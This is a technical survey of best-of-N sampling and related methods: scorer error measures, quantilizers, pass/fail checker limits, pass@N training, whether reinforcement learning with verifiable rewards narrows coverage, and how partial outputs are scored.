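### Is a well-chosen N good enough?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N, with the best possible N, makes full use of its samples, mainly because they measure success and the scorer's errors differently.

Huang and colleagues measure success by expected true quality. Let ε again be the scorer's root-mean-square error and C the coverage coefficient of the target. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and once N is large enough relative to C, they prove that best-of-N falls short of the target by at most a constant times

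C × ln(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

As N grows, the risk of never drawing a good output shrinks, but the term for the risk of selecting an error, √N × ε, grows. This term follows from the N-fold ceiling, which limits the mean squared error on returned outputs to at most N × ε². The average error is therefore at most the square root of that limit, √N × ε.

Even a scoring function with a small average error can make best-of-N sampling much worse than taking a single sample. Suppose 99% of a model's outputs have a quality of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, while the other 1% have a quality of 0 and a score of 0.51. The root-mean-square error is only about 0.05, but best-of-100 returns a bad output 63% of the time, and average quality falls from 0.495 for a single sample to 0.18.

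Choosing N well balances the two parts of the bound, but Huang and colleagues prove that this is not always enough. For some problems with modest C, the shortfall of best-of-N is at least on the order of ε^(2/3) for every N, while the limit for selection procedures in general is on the order of √C × ε. If ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001 respectively, ignoring constants, logarithms and C. They attribute the gap to the fact that increasing N is the only way to find better candidates, but also makes the procedure select more strongly for high scores.

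Sriraman and Block (2026) object to both measures in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which sample best-of-N chooses. Squared error also requires a numerical measure of quality, which comparison data do not contain. They therefore measure the scorer by its pairwise error, ε_pw. For two random samples, the error is 1 if the scorer reverses their true order, ½ if they tie in either the scorer's ranking or the true ranking but not both, and 0 otherwise. They measure success by the win rate against a fresh sample, judged by true quality instead of by the score.

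Under these definitions, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most a constant times

N × ε_pw × ln(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / ln(1/ε_pw)

E_M is the part of the target distribution that can't be reached if no output may become more than M times as likely. For example, if the target gives an output probability 0.3 and the model gives it 0.001, setting M to 100 allows a probability of at most 0.1 and leaves 0.2 out of reach. Sriraman and Block also prove that every procedure that can only sample and score outputs has essentially this trade-off on some problem. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

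The two results are compatible because an exceptional output has only a slightly higher win rate than a good one. Suppose one sample in a thousand has quality 1 and the rest are spread between 0 and 0.1. An output in the top 1% wins at least 99% of comparisons even if its quality is only 0.1. Finding the exceptional output adds at most one percentage point to the win rate but multiplies quality by ten. As Sriraman and Block point out, the worst cases of Huang and colleagues rely on rare outputs of this kind, which hardly affect win rate.

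The choice of error measure also matters, because neither pairwise error nor squared error bounds the other. Multiplying correct scores by a thousand leaves pairwise error at zero but makes squared error enormous. Tiny scoring errors can reorder outputs that are almost equally good, which makes pairwise error large while squared error stays negligible. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected quality.

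For tasks with only right and wrong answers, expected quality and win rate differ only by a constant factor, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in both analyses. For open-ended writing, how close best-of-N comes to optimal depends on whether the user cares how much better the output is or only that it is better.

The case for best-of-N is weaker when the opponent is another system, as in benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4. Sriraman and Block's bound then multiplies the error term by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an output to the model's. If a much stronger opponent often writes answers that the model almost never produces, L can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

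### Limiting selection separately from N

According to both papers, best-of-N can get worse as N grows, and each proposes a rule that sets the strictness of selection independently of the number of samples.

Huang and colleagues maximise the expected score minus a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which in their definition equals (C − 1)/2, with C now the coverage coefficient of the returned distribution. The reason for this penalty is that the average error under that distribution can be as large as √C × ε. Keeping C small limits how much error the selection can exploit. The resulting rule multiplies the probability of each output y by

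max(0, (s(y) − λ) / β)

where s(y) is its score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the rule chooses λ so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below λ get no probability, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line.

If four samples score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, setting β = 0.1 gives λ = 0.55 and probabilities of 87.5%, 12.5%, 0 and 0. Raising β to 0.3 lowers λ to 0.27 and changes the probabilities to 53%, 28%, 19% and 0. In practice, the system estimates λ from a batch of samples, then considers samples in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

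For scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues' rule raises an output's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1/β, or about 20 when β = 0.05, however many samples it uses. With unlimited samples, the KL penalty behind soft best-of-N allows a factor of around e^(1/β), or nearly 500 million for the same β. Huang and colleagues prove that their rule reaches the general limit of order √C × ε when β is well chosen, and that for any fixed β its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. But the best β depends on C and ε, which the developer usually does not know.

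Huang and colleagues' experiments support their claim about stability better than their claim about higher quality. With Phi-3-Mini and the OASST scorer on GSM8K, their new rule gained 0.9%, while best-of-8,192 lost 5.6%. With ArmoRM, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% for best-of-N. Many of the differences across tasks and scorers were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because it used the best β for each task while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues suspect the differences are small because the tasks have right-or-wrong answers, and theory predicts that best-of-N does well on such tasks.

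Sriraman and Block's simpler rule draws N samples, keeps the N/M with the highest scores (rounded up), and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks at random from the top 50. If N is no larger than M, only one sample remains, so the rule is the same as ordinary best-of-N.

A quantilizer, a term Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, samples at random from the top fraction of a distribution instead of taking the maximum. Picking at random from the top 1/M of N samples is one example. For large N, it gives the same distribution as rejection sampling with a threshold that accepts the top 1/M of outputs. Because the cutoff is a rank within each request's own samples, the scores don't need a common zero across requests.

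The quantilizer's guarantee holds for any harm, including one that the scorer does not measure. If N is large, no output becomes more than about M times as likely, so the expected harm is at most about M times that of a single sample. For win rate, Sriraman and Block bound the shortfall by a constant times E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/N. Only the 1/N term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows.

In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs were bad but had the highest score, best-of-1,000 returns a bad output almost every time. A quantilizer with M = 20 returns one about 20% of the time. The chi-squared rule with β = 0.05 returns one only 1.2% of the time, because the bad outputs lead by just 0.01 points and the rule gives little weight to such a small lead. Taking the size of the lead into account helps when score differences are meaningful, but it can mislead when only the order is reliable. Sriraman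 and Block construct problems where the chi-squared rule's shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times the quantilizer's.

A quantilizer still requires choosing M, and a cautious choice limits good outputs as much as bad ones. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method where protection against a large N isn't needed.

### Pass/fail checkers and false acceptances

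A checker that only accepts or rejects can make two kinds of mistakes, and they have very different consequences. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, t the probability that the checker accepts a correct sample, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A share p × t of all samples is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × f is wrong and accepted. Therefore

share of accepted outputs that are correct = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

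N does not appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they do not make an accepted output more likely to be correct. For a checker that accepts 90% of correct samples and 5% of wrong ones, the ceilings are:

| Single-sample accuracy p | Correct share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

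On a problem with p = 1%, the checker accepts at least one of a hundred samples almost every time, but the returned output is correct only about 15% of the time. Drawing a million samples would not raise that percentage.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument about programs that must pass incomplete unit tests in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). It implies a limit on how far repeated sampling can substitute for a better model. With the checker above, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time can't match a single attempt by a model that solves it 70% of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

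False rejections are much less serious. If f is zero, every accepted output is correct, and a low t only increases the number of samples needed, which averages about 1/(p × t). If f is not zero, it has to be small compared with p. For 90% of accepted outputs to be correct at p = 1%, the checker can accept only about one in a thousand wrong samples.

Running the same tests again does not help, because a wrong program that passed once will usually pass again. A second checker would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Requiring both to accept a program lowers the chance of accepting a correct one (t) from 0.9 to 0.81 and the chance of accepting a wrong one (f) from 0.05 to 0.0025. When 1% of samples are correct (p = 1%), this raises the ceiling from 15% to 77%. The real gain could be much smaller, because two test suites may omit the same unusual input, in which case their errors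 are not independent.

The formula also applies to numerical scores, since any threshold turns a score into a pass/fail verdict. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the scorer's ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic). Suppose p is 10% and a scorer has these three thresholds:

| Threshold | Correct samples accepted | Wrong samples accepted | Correct share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
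| Loose | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Strict | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| Very strict | 2% | 0.2% | 53% |

As N grows, best-of-N returns an output from an ever smaller top fraction of the scores, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. With this scorer, accuracy would rise and then fall. Dorner and colleagues (2025) showed that the shape of the ROC curve determines the accuracy of best-of-N on a problem, and that with unlimited samples only the curve's slope near its origin matters. This slope, m, is the ratio t/f at the strictest thresholds, and accuracy tends to p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

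This slope depends on the tails of the distribution of scoring errors. If a correct answer adds one point to the score and the errors are normal, the slope is infinite and accuracy approaches 100%. If the errors follow a power law, the slope is 1 and accuracy returns to p, the accuracy of a single sample. A slope below 1 brings accuracy below p. Summary measures such as the area under the whole curve barely depend on this corner, so they are a weak guide to accuracy at large N.

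### When ranking is all that matters

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so with a scorer that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, it always picks the best of its samples.

A scorer that works for best-of-N can be a poor basis for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and reward variance as the variance of its scores over the language model's outputs. Training needs both accuracy and variance. If the language model's usual outputs all score between 0.500 and 0.501, best-of-N can still pick the best one, but the scores give training almost no direction. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold smaller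 variance makes it ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise true quality than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate reward model with higher variance sometimes produced better results than training on the true reward. The variance depends on the model being trained, so the same reward model can suit one language model but not another. Razin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a reward model for training.

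Benchmark accuracy is more informative for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues (2025) report that results on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers, correlate strongly with best-of-N performance. But a scorer can have high average accuracy and still make errors among its highest scores. A scorer whose only mistake is to place the worst 0.5% of outputs above all the others still ranks about 99% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-200 with that scorer returns one of those outputs 63% of the time.

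## Which sampling distributions are useful under a given scoring function

A developer who plans to filter outputs can change the sampling distribution as well as the scorer. The distribution that works best for a single sample is often a poor one to filter, because best-of-N keeps only one output from each batch. The best distribution to filter depends on what the scorer can detect.

### Exact pass/fail checkers

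Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. Each sample from model A has a 0.3 probability of solving any given problem. Each sample from model B has a 0.6 probability of solving a problem in one half of the set and no chance of solving one in the other half. Both models solve 30% of problems on average with a single sample, but as the number of independent samples grows, A's success rate approaches 100% while B's approaches 50%.

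| N | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Model B can never exceed 50%. A model that solved every problem with probability 0.067 would match it at N = 10, despite solving less than a quarter as many problems with one sample.

If a model already solves a problem often, raising its success probability further adds little to pass@N. At N = 10, lowering the probability on one problem from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces pass@10 on that problem by about 0.1 percentage points, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 on another adds 65 points. For a fixed average success probability, pass@N is therefore highest when the probability is the same on every problem. With an exact checker and a large N, a sampling distribution with a small chance of success on every problem will solve more problems on average than one with a high chance on some and no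 chance on others.

### Graded scores

When quality varies by degree, filtering benefits from a long upper tail. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The scores then have mean μ and standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). Let m_N be the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for N = 16. On average, the winning score exceeds μ by m_N × √(σ² + τ²).

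Only part of that lead is quality. For normal variables, the expected share is σ² / (σ² + τ²), the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from quality. Multiplying the lead by this share gives

average quality of the best-of-N output = μ + m_N × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With exact scores, τ is 0 and the formula reduces to μ + m_N × σ.

Suppose model A's outputs have a mean quality of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and model B's outputs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

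| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-16, exact scores | 1.88 | 2.27 |
| Best-of-16, scoring error of 0.25 for A and 2 for B | 1.79 | 1.29 |

With exact scores, B overtakes A at N = 4. B's average output is worse than A's, but its best outputs are better, and exact scores let best-of-N sampling select them.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a model that outputs a single number. The reward is the square of the number if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. The model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, and training can only move the mean. With one sample, the average reward is about 0.63 for a mean of 0.8 but only about 0.43 for a mean of 1, because half of the samples then exceed 1 and receive no reward. With the best of 16 samples, the mean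 of 1 does better, averaging about 0.97 compared with 0.90, because the samples above 1 don't matter as long as another lands just below it.

### Scorers that are reliable only on familiar outputs

In the last row of the table, the scorer makes larger errors on B's outputs than on A's. This can easily happen with a learned scorer, because a model with more varied outputs produces more that are unlike the scorer's training data. Sriraman and Block include this limit in their theory by assuming that the reward model is accurate on typical outputs, meaning samples from the original model. If a developer changes the model so that some outputs become ten times as likely, the scorer's mean squared error on the new samples can be up to ten times as large, even before any selection.

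In the example, selection improves both models by 0.79, so A keeps its lead of 0.5. More samples do not help B catch up, because the two gains are equal at every N. B's greater variety lets it overtake A at N = 16 only if the scoring error on B's outputs stays below about 0.94. Measuring the scorer's accuracy on samples from the old distribution would not show whether the error is that low.

### Complete successes and near misses

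A pass/fail checker applied only to complete outputs gives no credit for nearly correct ones. Suppose one model always gets exactly nine of ten steps right, while another gets every step right in 20% of its outputs and every step wrong in the rest. The first model has the higher per-step accuracy, 90% compared with 20%, but best-of-16 with this checker never succeeds with it and succeeds 97% of the time with the second. A person willing to correct one step would choose the first model.

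The model must therefore already produce a complete success about once in N samples, which is difficult on long tasks. For a correct 100-step solution to appear once in 100 samples, the model must get each step right about 95.5% of the time. If its accuracy per step is well below that, sampling more varied complete outputs is unlikely to help unless it also raises the chance of a complete success.

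### Temperature

The simplest way to change the distribution is to change the temperature T. The system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the right token has probability 0.01 and the only alternative has 0.99, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the right token's probability to 0.091. If the right token instead has probability 0.99, the same change lowers it to 0.909.

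Suppose an easy problem takes ten of these 0.99 choices, and a hard problem takes the same ten plus one where the right token has probability 0.01. Suppose also that any wrong choice ruins the solution.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, one sample | 90% | 38% |
| Hard problem, one sample | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Average over both, one sample | 46% | 21% |
| Average over both, 100 samples | 80% | 99% |

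The higher temperature more than halves single-sample accuracy but is clearly better with 100 samples and an exact checker. Raising the temperature too far lowers the success rate on the hard problem, which falls back to 2.5% at T = 3 because errors on routine choices outweigh the gain on the difficult one.

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2025), Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best temperature rose with N when they used an exact checker, but lower temperatures generally worked better with a learned verifier. Accuracy with the verifier tended to fall as N grew, and it fell faster at high temperatures. The researchers suggest that high temperatures produced more bad samples and that the verifier sometimes ranked one of them first. A temperature tuned on pass@N can therefore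 be too high for the scorer that will choose the answer.

The best temperature and number of samples also depend on the difficulty of the problem. Low temperatures with few samples worked well for easy problems, while harder ones needed higher temperatures and more samples, so using one temperature for all requests is a compromise.

### Prompt variety

Another option is to give the model different instructions for different samples, such as asking for an algebraic solution in some and a geometric one in others. This can change the overall approach while leaving the routine steps reliable, whereas temperature adds randomness to every token, including those the model would have got right.

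Suppose model B from the pass/fail example fails on half of the problems because it always takes the same approach. With a second instruction, it solves those problems with probability 0.6 per sample but fails on the others. Using each instruction for five of the ten samples gives five useful attempts per problem, and at least one of them succeeds 99% of the time. Model A, which solves every problem with probability 0.3 per sample, reaches 97% with ten samples. Choosing model B's instruction at random for each sample would also give 97%, because some problems would by chance get fewer than five useful attempts.

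The gain from using several instructions depends on their having different weaknesses. Ten rewordings that all lead to the same approach leave the same problems unsolved. An instruction can also change an answer's tone or length, and a learned scorer may give one style higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Fine-tuning for best-of-N

Training can shape the distribution more precisely. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model writes an expert's answer. Chow and colleagues instead raise the probability that best-of-N returns that answer, which requires the model to write it and the verifier to rank it above the other samples. In their reinforcement-learning version, the model writes N answers, the verifier selects one, and the true reward of the selected answer determines the update.

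The effect of training depended on which scorer selected the answers during training. With the learned verifier, Gemma 2B learned to write answers that this verifier ranks well. Its best-of-32 accuracy with the verifier rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, but its pass@32 did not improve significantly. With the true reward, the model learned to write at least one correct answer among 32 samples more often. Its pass@32 rose from 60% to 67%, but its best-of-32 accuracy with the learned verifier rose much less.

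In contrast, training for a single attempt reduced coverage. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@16 from 61.6% to 59.8%, while one of the best-of-N methods raised it to 67.1%. Best-of-N training doesn't have to lower single-sample accuracy. On MATH, training with the learned verifier also raised it from 22% to 26%.

### Transforming the reward

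In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) keep the usual training algorithm but change the reward. They want a model that beats the original when both use the same inference procedure, with a KL penalty for moving far from the original. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning with this penalty finds the best such model if the reward is transformed in a particular way. An output's transformed reward is the rate at which the win rate grows as that output becomes more likely.

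The practical method first replaces each raw score with the output's percentile u among the original model's outputs for the same request, then applies a transformation suited to the inference procedure, and finally trains on the result. The percentiles put all requests on a common scale, and according to the paper, the first step alone reduced reward hacking.

For best-of-N, their formula makes the reward at the start of training proportional to u^(2N−1), apart from a constant. With N = 1, the reward is proportional to u, so the median output gets half as much as the best. With N = 4, it is proportional to u⁷, so the median output gets less than 1% as much as the best, and an output at the 90th percentile gets 48%. Improving a mediocre output has almost no value because best-of-4 will rarely return it.

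A different procedure can require the opposite reward shape. An attacker who resubmits a harmful request until the model complies effectively receives the worst of N outputs. The reward should then be steep at the bottom, because a single bad output is enough to do damage, and nearly flat at the top. In tests of helpfulness, summarisation and harmlessness, the method improved win rates under the relevant procedure by 3–8% over other training methods.

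### Training directly on pass@N

For exact checkers, training can maximise pass@N itself. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^N with respect to p is

N × (1 − p)^(N−1)

Pass@N training gives this weight to an improvement on a problem with success probability p. Ordinary training gives every problem a weight of 1.

| Success probability p | Weight at N = 32 | Chance that 32 samples include a correct one |
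|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 0 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 23 | 28% |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 0.3% |

The weight moves effort towards hard problems. But if a problem almost never produces a correct sample, there is nothing to reinforce, however large the weight, as the last column shows. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning provide no learning signal.

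Walder and Karkhanis turn the formula into a training rule that works with n samples per problem and any target N up to n. Each correct sample gets a weight of N/n. Each wrong sample gets that weight multiplied by the chance that N − 1 of the other samples, picked at random, include a correct one. With eight samples and N = 4, a single correct sample gets 0.5 and the seven wrong ones get 0.21 each, so the update favours the correct one. If five of the eight are correct, any group of four must include a correct one, so all eight get 0.5 and the update no longer favours correct answers. For graded rewards, a related rule maximises the average of the highest reward among N samples.

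They trained Gemma2-9B for several values of N and tested each version on MATH:

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 22.24% | 30.73% | 37.08% | 42.59% |
| N = 4 | 21.25% | 34.93% | 41.71% | 47.05% |
| N = 8 | 20.69% | 33.68% | 42.62% | 48.37% |

Each version did best at the number of samples it was trained for, and the version trained for eight was also best at sixteen. Similarly, training Llama3.1-8B with N = 8 instead of N = 1 lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points and raised pass@16 by 5 points. The loss may be avoidable, since Walder and Karkhanis report that changing N during training improved both measures. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) instead keeps pass@1 as the objective but preserves the learning signal from rare correct samples.

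### Does reinforcement learning narrow coverage?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with the base models they were trained from, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as N grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at N = 128. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and that it often loses some.

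An early reply questioned the measurement because, in mathematics, many samples give a model many chances to reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a sample as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every N. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the correct-answer samples for the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found the pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

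More seriously, many of the published crossings may be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that the points on a pass@N curve reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each N cannot establish that two curves cross. He tested nine public RLVR models at token limits of 3,000 to 16,000 and required evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Only one model met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after he corrected for the number of comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence.

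Token limits also distorted the comparison. Base models tend to write longer solutions, and a solution cut off by the limit counts as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's samples, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, an RLVR model trained from that base model. The two models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000, but without enough statistical support, and at 32,000 with enough support.

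Yang then tested four RLVR models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model as N grew. DeepScaleR led by 7.6 points at N = 1 and trailed by 2.0 at N = 128, and ProRL led by 11.4 and trailed by 2.1. For the two models with 7 billion parameters, the evidence did not support a loss. In separate training runs from a single 1.5-billion-parameter base model, all four RLVR versions fell behind at around N = 200 and stayed behind up to N = 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. The narrowing therefore occurs only in some models, and it is small.

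Hard problems became easier on average after RLVR, and the loss came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could solve but that dropped to no observed successes. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME competition problems in 14 of 128 samples. After training, ProRL solved the first in 105 of 128 samples and the second in none. On the problems they no longer solved, the trained models usually repeated a single wrong answer. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when the trained model started from up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

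Several papers attribute the loss to which solutions and problems training reinforces. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct solutions can disappear before they are sampled often enough to be reinforced. In his experiments, anchoring the model to its base improved both pass@1 and coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that RLVR makes new problems solvable, but that overtraining on problems the model can already solve hides this gain. One success in the usual eight samples per problem suggests a p of about 12.5%, which already makes pass@256 nearly 100%. More training on that problem can hardly improve coverage at N = 256, but it can change how the model approaches other problems.

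*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives conditions under which some loss is unavoidable. It treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies, each with its own success rate on each problem. Making one strategy more likely must make at least one other less likely. If each strategy is the only one that can solve some problems, the problems that depend on the less likely strategy become harder. For example, suppose that 70% of problems need the first of the two approaches from the prompt example and the rest need the second. A model that uses each approach half the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If training makes it use the first approach 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@10 falls to 84%.

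The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without loss. Even when success falls on some problems, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large N only if the base model's hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success. Liu also fixes each strategy's success rates, so his theoretical model cannot represent strategies that improve or emerge during training. Whether RLVR can produce such strategies is the main point in dispute.

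The evidence on that point is mixed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which RLVR occasionally produced correct solutions beyond the base model's reach. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that such gains can be temporary. On two benchmarks, coverage grew partway through training but ended below where it started. A developer who intends to filter samples should therefore compare pass@N for the base and trained models at the planned N, with a token limit that neither model often reaches. Going by Yang's figures, the trained model will usually be better at small N.

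### Adapting the selection rule to the scores

Even when the sampling distribution is fixed, one can still adapt the selection rule to it. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this in a model that can be solved analytically, where outputs are numbers and the score falls with the squared distance from the judge's preferred number. If that number is far from the truth, over-optimisation begins beyond some number of samples.

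They find that the most accurate judge is not generally the best one for soft selection. Suppose the model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the right answer is 1. With many samples and β = 2, soft best-of-N returns outputs that average halfway between the model's mean and the number the judge scores highest. A judge that scores 1 highest gives an average of 0.5, while one that scores 2 highest gives an average of 1, because its overestimate offsets the model's bias. Ordinary best-of-N with many samples removes this advantage, since it returns the output closest to the number the judge scores highest.

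Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule separately for each request. Their method chooses between soft best-of-N, whose weights grow exponentially with the score, and a cautious rule like that of Huang and colleagues, whose weights grow in a straight line. It normalises scores to between 0 and 1 and gives an output with score s the weight

(1 + (α − 1) × s / λ)^(1/(α − 1))

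where λ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. As α approaches 1, the rule becomes soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight is linear in the score.

The value of α depends on how the highest scores are distributed. In this paper, a heavy tail means that many outputs score close to the maximum of 1, which differs from the heavy-tailed scoring errors discussed earlier. When high scores are rare, the method selects aggressively to avoid missing them. When many outputs score near the maximum, small differences among them are more likely to reflect scoring errors, so the method selects more cautiously.

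It measures the tail with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. The estimator takes the K highest scores and computes how far each one lies from 1, compared with the next score below them:

κ = average of ln( (1 − s_(K+1)) / (1 − s_(i)) ) over the top K scores

The method then sets α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across requests. Suppose K = 3, κ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. If the four highest scores for a request are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50, then κ is 0.17 and α is 1.25. If they are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, then κ is 2.23 and α is 1.82. The top output is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the fourth in the first case, but only 1.3 times as likely in the second, even though its lead in score is almost twice as large. Soft best-of-N with the same λ would give ratios of 2.7 and 6.7.

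Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models and four reward models, using up to 1,024 samples. As N grew, ordinary and soft best-of-N tended to improve and then decline, while the cautious rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule and avoided the later decline. Results on general instructions were similar, but those tests used another reward model to measure true quality.

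The estimate of κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters. The formula for α is also a heuristic, as the paper acknowledges. A more basic limitation is that the method uses only the scores, so it applies the same rule to two requests with the same scores even if the scorer is accurate on one and badly wrong on the other.

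## How an unfinished output can be scored

The step checker in the ten-step example was never wrong. Few tasks have such a checker, so a developer who wants feedback during generation must decide what the score of a prefix should measure and then build something that estimates it.

### Four meanings of a prefix score

Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 24 and has written three steps: "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 58" and "I should check 17 × 4 again". The second step is wrong because 17 × 4 is 68. Suppose also that the model's chance of reaching the right answer, 408, is 90% after the first step, 10% after the second and 40% after the third. Four common scoring methods would give this unfinished output different scores.

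| Meaning of the score | Result after the third step |
|---|---|
| Correctness: every step so far is right | No |
| Possibility: at least one continuation reaches a right answer | Yes |
| Value: the probability that this model will reach a right answer | 40% |
| Progress: the change in value caused by the last step | +30 points |

A system that keeps only error-free prefixes would discard this one. A system that compares values would return to the first step, where the chance of success was 90%. A system that rewards progress would encourage the model to check its work, as it did in the third step.

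Possibility, meaning whether an unfinished output can still succeed, is rarely informative for text, because a model can nearly always write that it made a mistake and start again. It matters more for software agents, which can take irreversible actions such as deleting a file. Value, meaning how likely the output is to succeed, depends on which model finishes it, since a stronger model would recover from mistakes more often. Correctness does not depend on the model, but the steps so far can all be correct without making progress toward a solution.

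### Step labels from people

Outcome supervision trains a scorer on judgments of final results, while process supervision trains it on judgments of individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer, so it estimated value. The process reward model estimated correctness. To train it, human raters marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A step counted as a major mistake if it was wrong or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

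The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among right answers, how often the reasoning contained an error. In each case the system drew 96 finished solutions and selected one.

| Training of the model | Selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
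| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as training on worked solutions, but more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. One solution gave the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after stating that there are "2 days in a day".

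The choice between the two reward models made little difference. The reasoning-error rates are imprecise because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 4.4% rate would be 0.6% if both raters had to find an error and 8.3% if one was enough.

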